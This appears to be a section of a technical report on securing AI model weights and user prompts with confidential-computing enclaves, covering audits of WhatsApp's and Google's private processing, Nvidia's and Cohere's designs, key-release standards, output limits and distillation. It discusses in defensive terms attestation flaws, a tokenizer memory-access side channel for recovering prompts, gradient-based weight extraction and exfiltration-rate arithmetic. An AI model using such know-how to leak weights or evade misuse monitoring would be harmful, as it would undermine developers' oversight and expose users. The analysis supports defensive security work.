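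### What the audits found

Meta commissioned two audits before it launched the service. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*, and listed 21 findings. Trail of Bits listed 28 in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) and rated eight of them as high severity. Several would be just as dangerous in a system that protects weights:

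- Attestation reports contained no fresh challenge, so an attacker who had stolen one enclave's keys could have posed as a Meta server indefinitely.
- The WhatsApp app believed the firmware version that the server reported. Compromised old firmware could have claimed to be up to date. The app now compares the version with a certificate signed by AMD.
- The enclave loaded settings after the hardware had measured the software. An insider at Meta could have used one of these settings to load malicious code without changing the measurement.
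- The measurement also omitted the tables that describe the machine's hardware, which is the gap that the BadAML attack exploits.
- The app accepted attestations from machines that did not belong to Meta.
- The software that ran models on GPUs did not verify the GPUs' own attestation.

By launch, Meta had fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Meta chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and explained why. Trail of Bits says that negative testing, in which testers feed a system malicious inputs or make its components misbehave, would have caught many of the flaws. They were mistakes in how Meta used the hardware, and Trail of Bits expects other companies to repeat them.

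NCC Group's review of Google's service took 100 person-days, and its most notable findings were low-risk. One was that an attacker might identify users by timing the traffic through Google's relay. Google replied that the traffic of many simultaneous users makes this difficult. Google also told the reviewers it had fixed some issues and was working on others.

These results don't show that Google's service is safer than Meta's. The review of Google's service excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform and the phone apps, and several of the most serious flaws at Meta were in the equivalent parts of its system.

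### Why private prompts do not mean protected weights

The same kind of enclave can protect prompts or weights, but either can leak while the other stays secret. For example, an operator might store its weights unencrypted on an ordinary disk and load them into an enclave when the server starts. A user's phone checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt for the enclave. The operator's administrators can't read the prompt, but they can copy the weights from the disk.

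A deployment can protect the weights but leave users' prompts exposed. This happens if the weights arrive encrypted and the key-release service gives the key only to an approved enclave, but a web server outside the enclave decrypts the users' connections. The administrators can then log every prompt.

Some attacks can expose users' prompts but not the model's weights. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) discusses one such attack on the tokenizer, the program that converts a prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of text in a table. The table's position in memory stays fixed while the server runs. A malicious host can't read the encrypted table, but it can observe which addresses the program uses and work out the text from them. An earlier team used this method on Intel's TDX to reconstruct prompts that were more than 90% similar to the originals.

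A standard defence hides the pattern by constantly moving entries, but it made the tokenizer about 19 times slower. Lee and colleagues instead keep several shuffled copies of the table and reshuffle the used ones in the background. On a server with an H100, the first token took no longer than usual for most of the tested models.

Hiding who sent a request is another protection that works only for prompts. It makes the server handling a particular person's messages harder to find, but an attacker can steal the weights from any server that runs the model.

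### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

AI providers normally look for misuse by scanning prompts and answers and investigating suspicious accounts. They can't do this if an enclave hides the conversations from them. A laboratory that only wants to protect its weights can still look for misuse, because the enclave can pass conversations to the laboratory's monitoring system.

A provider that has promised not to read prompts can still run automatic filters inside the enclaves. Google does this with a group of servers it calls AI Safety Modules, which check each answer for policy violations and copyrighted material. The filter can block an answer without any employee seeing it, but staff can't study what it missed. A service that deletes everything after each request can also hardly recognise a dangerous project that a user has split into harmless-looking questions.

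OpenAI has said that its long-term plans for ChatGPT include encryption that would keep conversations private even from the company, with an exception for serious cases. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and OpenAI might pass threats to someone's life, plans to harm others or cybersecurity threats to a small team of human reviewers. This exception would let some conversations leave the enclave, so users' privacy depends on how narrow the criteria are and whether outsiders can see them change. Attestation could show which version of the automated filter is running, but publishing the filter so that outsiders could judge it would also help people evade it.

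Another proposal is for the hardware to sign a record of the rules that applied. OPAQUE announced a format for such records, TRACE, in August 2026 (OPAQUE, 2026). Each record lists which software ran, which policies it enforced and which tools an AI agent used. An auditor could use it to confirm that a provider had not switched off its filter, but not that the filter recognised every harmful request.

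Some information remains visible to the provider. In Cohere's encrypted service, for example, the company can still see which model a customer uses, when requests are made and the volume of data. This information could reveal an unusual surge in use, but not whether a customer is asking about vaccines or biological weapons.

### Nvidia's design for closed models on customers' machines

A company that wants to use a closed model usually has to send its data to the developer or a cloud provider. It can keep its data by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but anyone can download that model's weights. Nvidia has proposed a reference architecture that delivers an encrypted closed model to machines the customer controls. An approved enclave on those machines decrypts the weights, so the customer can't read them, and the developer doesn't see the prompts or answers. Nvidia describes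 an example built with components from the software companies Canonical and Fortanix, but doesn't name a developer that uses the design.

The model's developer writes the policy for releasing the key, and a key-release authority applies it. The customer decides who may use the model and what the system logs. The platform operator, which may be the customer or a contractor, runs the server and can shut the service down, but it receives neither the key nor the unencrypted weights.

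The developer can stop the service by refusing to release the key the next time the enclave starts. But a customer that wants to keep using a withdrawn model could leave the enclave running. To prevent this, the developer could make the program require a new approval every day and erase the weights if none arrives. The customer would then depend on the developer's approval service.

Nvidia states that the design does not protect against side channels or physical attacks. This gap is more serious on a customer's premises than in a cloud data centre, because the possible thief is the customer, who owns the building and can take their time opening the server. A list of accepted chips doesn't help, since the developer has to include the customer's own chips. With current Intel and AMD processors, the developer should assume that a determined customer could obtain the weights.

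Privacy for the customer also makes model distillation easier. A developer that serves its model from its own cloud can notice an account that sends millions of unusual prompts and limit or close it. When the model runs on the customer's machine, the developer sees neither the prompts nor the answers, and under Nvidia's division of roles, it gets no operational logs. The customer could collect as many answers as the hardware can produce and train another model on them. A limit on the number of answers would have to be part of the measured program, and a customer with heavy legitimate use might not accept one.

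Among the frontier laboratories, Google has come closest to offering a closed model on customers' hardware with this protection. In April 2025 Google and Nvidia announced that customers would be able to run Gemini in their own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud, on Blackwell servers with confidential computing. Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have announced an equivalent for their closed models.

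### Cohere's encrypted service

Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted sometimes suits the same customers better, but it does not put a model on their machines. Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview* describes it as "private AI without self-hosting", a service that Cohere manages on dedicated servers in the United States, with the European Union and Canada to follow. The service was still in beta according to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*.

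The service uses confidential virtual machines and Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. Software on the customer's side checks the attestation and encrypts each request before sending it. The enclave generates the keys that protect this traffic, so neither Cohere nor the cloud provider has them. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* also describes keys for memory, but no key for the weights and no service that releases one after attestation. The service also runs open models such as Gemma and Qwen, which would not need such a key. The enclave should stop a cloud administrator from reading the weights of Cohere's own models in memory, but the documentation doesn't establish that they are protected in storage.

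Cohere's enclaves share their traffic keys with other enclaves that pass attestation, so that any server in the fleet can answer a request. A forged attestation report might therefore give an attacker a key that decrypts requests to many servers, unless Cohere also restricts which machines can join the fleet.

Cohere acknowledges that side channels and physical attacks remain risks and that the infrastructure operator can stop or restart the service. Some firmware from the hardware and cloud companies is closed source, so customers can confirm its version but not examine how it works. Customers must also trust Intel's attestation service, which verifies the enclaves for them.

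### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for the key-release rules of developers that send weights to customers. The developer signs a list of conditions for decrypting the weights, such as which hardware and software the customer must use. A key broker, which has the same role as a key-release service, sends the key only to an enclave whose attestation meets these conditions. If the conditions change, the developer can withdraw access, although enclaves that are already running may keep the weights.

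OPAQUE, the company that makes the standard, says it has carried out the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in the Azure and Google clouds. It also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files.

Outsiders can run a public suite of 91 test cases, but it is separate from the test on the H100. The suite checks the protocol's logic with artificial certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of the GPU, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The public demonstration runs the broker and the enclave's program in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key.

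A developer whose software passes all 91 tests therefore knows that it makes the right decision when it receives test evidence, but not whether a real GPU's signature will pass, whether the server keeps the weights secret, or how the system behaves with a terabyte model on eight GPUs. The broker also can't tell a genuine report from one that an attacker has signed with a key stolen from a real chip. OPAQUE acknowledges this and cites the published research on physical attacks.

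### More buildings, some of them abroad

Whether such products make theft more likely depends on what the customer would otherwise use. If the developer would have handed over unencrypted weights under a contract, an enclave is a clear improvement, because a contract can forbid copying but can't prevent it. Once other organisations hold the weights, the developer's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", in the words of a paper by Microsoft and Nvidia on open-weight models (quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

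The comparison is less favourable if the developer would have kept the model in its own data centres. Suppose each site has a chance *p* of a theft in a given year, and that thefts at different sites are independent. The chance of at least one theft at *n* sites is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the chance of a theft at a single site, *p*, is 0.5% (an invented value), the chance of at least one theft across 50 sites is 22%. If enclaves made each of the 50 sites ten times safer, the total would fall to about 2.5%, still five times the 0.5% risk of a single site. Each site would have to be about 50 times safer to bring the total back to 0.5%.

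One flaw in Nvidia's firmware or in the approved program could expose the weights at every customer's site, and every customer would have to install the fix. A developer can withdraw a flawed program from its own servers within hours, but a customer may want to test the new version before installing it.

Ordinary security is also harder to enforce on customers' hardware. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, and estimates that an organisation could introduce them in six to 12 months. A developer that wants SL3 everywhere its model runs would have to persuade each customer to adopt the relevant controls and then inspect the results itself, or show that the enclave makes some controls unnecessary. It would also have to treat customers' administrators as potential insider threats.

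Hosting models abroad adds the risk that a foreign government seizes the servers or orders the operator to cooperate. Help Net Security reports that some customers want frontier models in "sovereign clouds", which keep data and computing within a country's legal borders. This makes the customer independent of the developer's government, but the developer then has to rely on the hardware to protect the weights from the customer's government. A state would have the equipment and time for the physical attacks that this hardware does not withstand.

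Delivering encrypted models to customers is reasonable when their theft would mainly be a commercial loss, as with a specialised or older model. If a model must be safe from theft by states, the developer should keep the weights in a few buildings it can guard and inspect, and let distant customers send their requests there.

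## Protecting weights during training and research, and in spare copies

An enclave that runs a model to answer users' prompts protects only the copy of the weights inside it. By the time a model reaches the public, its developer has usually made many other copies for training, testing, research and backup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to running a finished model, and warn that insecure backups may expose the weights.

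### Why the least protected copy matters most

A thief needs only one copy and will take the easiest one to reach. Suppose a developer runs 100 enclaves, each with a 0.01% chance of a theft in a given year, and has forgotten a copy on a research server, where the chance is 10%. (All these values are invented.) If thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ × 0.9 ≈ 10.9%

Perfect enclaves would reduce this only to 10%, whereas deleting the forgotten copy would reduce it to about 1%.

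RAND lists less secure copies of weights as a separate attack vector. These copies include backups, files left over from training, and temporary copies that a researcher never deleted. Other kinds of data have leaked this way. Attackers obtained Uber's user data from backups in a less secure environment. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations, because an access token gave wider permissions than intended.

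At SL2, RAND asks developers to block unauthorised copies or regularly search their networks for them. At SL3, the weights must be kept in only a few centrally managed places. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, and no more than 20 people should be able to make one. RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy on a server that no employee uses, so that any access to it raises an alert, but many experts consider such traps ineffective.

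### Who needs the weights at each stage

| Stage | Who or what needs access | Can an enclave provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and checkpoints | The training software | In principle, if it covers every accelerator in the run |
| Fine-tuning | The training software, with data and settings from researchers | Yes, if the settings cannot make it reveal weights |
| Evaluation | Testers who send prompts and read answers | Yes, in the same way as for users |
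| Interpretability research | Researchers who examine the model's internal values | Only with a separate limit on what leaves |
| Backups | Nobody, unless the main copy is lost | Not needed for storage, only for restoring the model |

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, so that a crash doesn't force the developer to start again. A late checkpoint can be almost as capable as the finished model. A training enclave could encrypt each checkpoint before storing it, and the key-release service could give the key only to another approved training enclave. Engineers could then restart a failed run without being able to read the weights.

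Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on a smaller dataset. RAND suggests supporting it with two narrow functions. One takes the numbers that represent an input and returns the outputs of the model's final layer. The other takes the gradients for those outputs, which describe how the error changes with each output, and returns the gradients for the input.

Even these functions can leak weights. If the model were a single layer, *y* = *Wx*, the gradient function would return *W*ᵀ*g* for a gradient *g*. A researcher who set one entry of *g* to 1 and the rest to 0 would get a complete row of *W*. Real models have many layers with nonlinear steps between them, which makes extraction much harder. RAND nevertheless treats preventing leaks through gradients as an open question, and would give only trusted researchers access to the functions.

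Evaluators can often use an even narrower interface that accepts text and returns only tokens or their scores. This also lets outside testers examine a model without receiving its weights. For sufficiently capable models, RAND rules out any separate interface that avoids the usual monitoring and limits, so these would apply to testers too.

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model works by studying its internal values. RAND notes that popular software for this work gives users full access to the weights. The research also conflicts with RAND's SL4 rule that an enclave may run only audited code and output only the model's response. A researcher who rewrites an experiment several times a day can't wait for an audit each time, and needs to see the internal values as well as the response. An enclave for research would have to accept unaudited code, so another safeguard would have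 to limit what that code can send out.

Backups are easier to protect because nobody needs to read them in normal operation, so the developer can store them encrypted and concentrate on protecting the keys. But a backup is useless if its key is lost, and a spare key gives thieves another target. At SL5, RAND forbids any way of recovering a lost key. A developer could reduce the risk of losing the model by keeping several copies encrypted under different keys, each protected as carefully as the others.

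### Two routes from training to the enclave

If a developer trains a model on ordinary servers, unencrypted weights exist outside any enclave until the developer encrypts the finished model. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to reduce this exposure.

One way to protect weights before they are encrypted is to tighten security on the servers that train the model and prepare it for the enclave, then destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted version is ready. This works with existing hardware and training software. However, an intruder could still copy the weights during training and keep that copy after the originals are destroyed.

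The developer also has to find everything it needs to destroy, including old checkpoints and disks from failed servers. RAND cites several companies that disposed of hard drives without properly erasing them. If the developer encrypts checkpoints from the start, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, even a forgotten one. Before destroying anything, the developer should confirm that the encrypted model loads and runs in its enclave.

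Developers can instead train the model inside a TEE and encrypt the finished weights there. Unencrypted weights then never exist outside the TEE, and even the developer's staff can't read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't cover the design of such a system in their paper, and they report no tests of one.

Confidential training is harder than confidential inference. The protection has to cover every accelerator and every link between them. Developers change training software often, and each change produces a new measurement that someone has to approve. Engineers also need detailed information to diagnose failing runs, and any log they receive could leak weights.

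There is little evidence on confidential training at scale. In the Blackwell benchmark, training was 10% to 20% slower, but the test used only eight GPUs. It shows that confidential training works on a single server, not that a laboratory could train a frontier model this way at a reasonable cost.

Fine-tuning is a more realistic first use. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. A model with one trillion weights would therefore need about 16 terabytes, plus working memory for the data being processed. A Vera Rubin rack has about 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory, so the job might fit inside one protected group of chips if the rack works as Nvidia describes.

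Under RAND's SL5 measures, training would take place on a network with no outside connections. The weights would go into the tamper-resistant device that RAND proposes for running models before leaving the network, and no other storage device could leave with them. This approach doesn't require confidential training, but the device does not yet exist as a product. Until it does, a developer could train on an isolated network, destroy the unencrypted copies afterwards, and use enclaves for fine-tuning and for serving users.

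### Giving researchers access without giving them a copy

RAND proposes two options at SL3 for researchers who need more than a narrow interface. They can run any code on a server that limits how much data comes out, or work with the weights freely on an isolated network. RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the server and 50 to use the network.

The limited server would have one connection that only accepts code and data, and another that returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a 1-terabyte model. (RAND gives the rate as "about 100 bits per second", apparently confusing bits with bytes, since 400 kilobytes an hour is about 111 bytes a second.) RAND also suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher, with a fixed maximum of, for example, 50 accounts.

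The table shows how long a thief who used the whole allowance would need to take a terabyte, or a tenth of that.

| RAND's example limit | Output per year | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour from one server (SL3) | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| 1% of a 1 TB model a year (SL3) | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| 5% of a 1 TB model a year (SL4) | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
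| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each (SL3) | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

The last column matters because RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. Under that assumption, 50 compromised accounts could leak a useful model in two months.

RAND's examples are also inconsistent. The 50 researchers' quotas add up to 60% of a 1-terabyte model per year, far above the 1% that RAND suggests as a total. To stay within 1%, the researchers would have to split 10 gigabytes a year, or about 17 megabytes each per month.

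Such a quota would change how interpretability researchers work. Suppose a model represents each token at each layer with 16,000 numbers of 2 bytes each, or 32 kilobytes. A researcher with 17 megabytes a month could export only about 530 of these sets. Researchers would have to run their analysis on the server and export only charts and summaries. RAND acknowledges that developers may need new tools for this, partly so that researchers don't use up their quotas by accident.

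Engineers working inside an isolated network can display as much data as they like, without quotas, because the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. This protection relies on people being unable to memorise or write down much of a terabyte. An isolated network costs more than the limited server and is harder to expand.

Isolation also fails in practice. RAND cites a report on 17 families of malware, all with suspected links to states, that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. One expert told RAND that isolation tests on classified networks find about 300 unintended communications a year. At SL4, RAND wants developers to run similar tests, using software inside the protected setup that repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact the internet.

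At SL5, up to 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network. For a 1-terabyte model, this is 12 times the SL4 limit, but several people must review each transfer, and each storage device can hold at most 1% of the weights. Security depends heavily on the reviewers, who would have to recognise weights disguised as research results.

### How output limits complement an enclave

An enclave stops outsiders from reading the weights, and an output limit slows how quickly a program inside the enclave can send them out. If an attacker takes over the serving software, a limit enforced by separate hardware outside the server would still apply and would give the developer time to notice. But the limit can't stop a 32-byte decryption key from leaking, so the developer needs the enclave as well.

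When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it was limiting outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights. It expected the limits eventually to become so low that an attacker would have difficulty taking the weights before being detected. The announcement didn't include the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some said the limits were an incredibly useful way to prevent theft and had little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmed that work.

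How much a limit on outgoing data hinders legitimate work depends on what the system does. At SL4, RAND's example limit of 5% of the model's size a year would let a protected setup with a 1-terabyte model send out about 1,600 bytes a second. At roughly 4 bytes per token, that is 400 tokens a second for all users together, which is very little for a public service. The developer could run many setups, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit, but a thief who controlled 20 of them could take a different 5% from each and have the whole model within a year. A training cluster that sends out only occasional reports could accept a much lower limit.

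Limits on outbound data also protect small models poorly. Under a limit of 50 gigabytes a month, an attacker could copy out a 10-gigabyte model in six days. RAND warns that limits may stop being workable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

### Imitating a model from its answers

Attackers can also learn from the answers that an enclave is supposed to send out. In model extraction, they try to calculate the weights from those answers. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary customer access to recover several OpenAI models' embedding matrices, which convert between tokens and internal numbers. Experts' opinions on extracting more ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

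Model distillation, or training another model on the original's answers, doesn't require the original weights. The new model may lack some of the original's abilities, and the attacker has to pay for the training. But the attacker has to extract far less data than a thief who copies the weights. For example, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes of text, or 0.4% of a terabyte. An output limit strict enough to prevent distillation would make the service nearly useless.

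RAND recommends limiting how fast each set of credentials can use the model, for example to 100 tokens a second. At that rate, one account would need 116 days to collect those million answers, but 100 accounts would need little more than a day. The developer therefore has to look for suspicious patterns across accounts as well as within each one. RAND suggests blocking queries that look like distillation and suspending accounts in severe cases. It considers its AI-specific defences less reliable than most of its other measures because the field is new.

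### Stealing the methods instead of the weights

A rival may also want to know how a laboratory builds its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report published in July (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the theft of "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include new architectures, training methods and ways to run models more cheaply. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

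Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before its publication could have made each later generation of their models more useful. They would still have needed computing power, data and skilled engineers, so stolen methods are most valuable to other well-equipped laboratories and states.

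The report draws on a literature review and the judgements of 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. It lists 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights, such as looking over an employee's shoulder or drawing information out of them in conversation. The workshop participants considered human intelligence (spying that gets information from people) the most serious threat. They said even an important idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

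An enclave gives research methods only limited protection. Someone with access to the weights can learn some of the methods used to produce them, so hiding the weights protects those methods from outsiders who have no other source. But the researchers who developed a method already know it, and it may also appear in code, documents and presentations. Output limits don't help either, since a few sentences may be enough to explain the idea. The laboratory's own AI tools are another risk, because a coding assistant with broad access might reveal a restricted project to employees who aren't supposed to know about it.

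Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means dividing information so that few people and systems have access to all of it. They define five security levels for insights, matched to the same five categories of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. The lower levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The upper two could require isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication.

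These restrictions would affect researchers' daily work far more than an enclave around a finished model would. A laboratory might therefore reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, an example from the report. A state or a well-funded rival could then learn the laboratory's methods and use them to train a comparable model.
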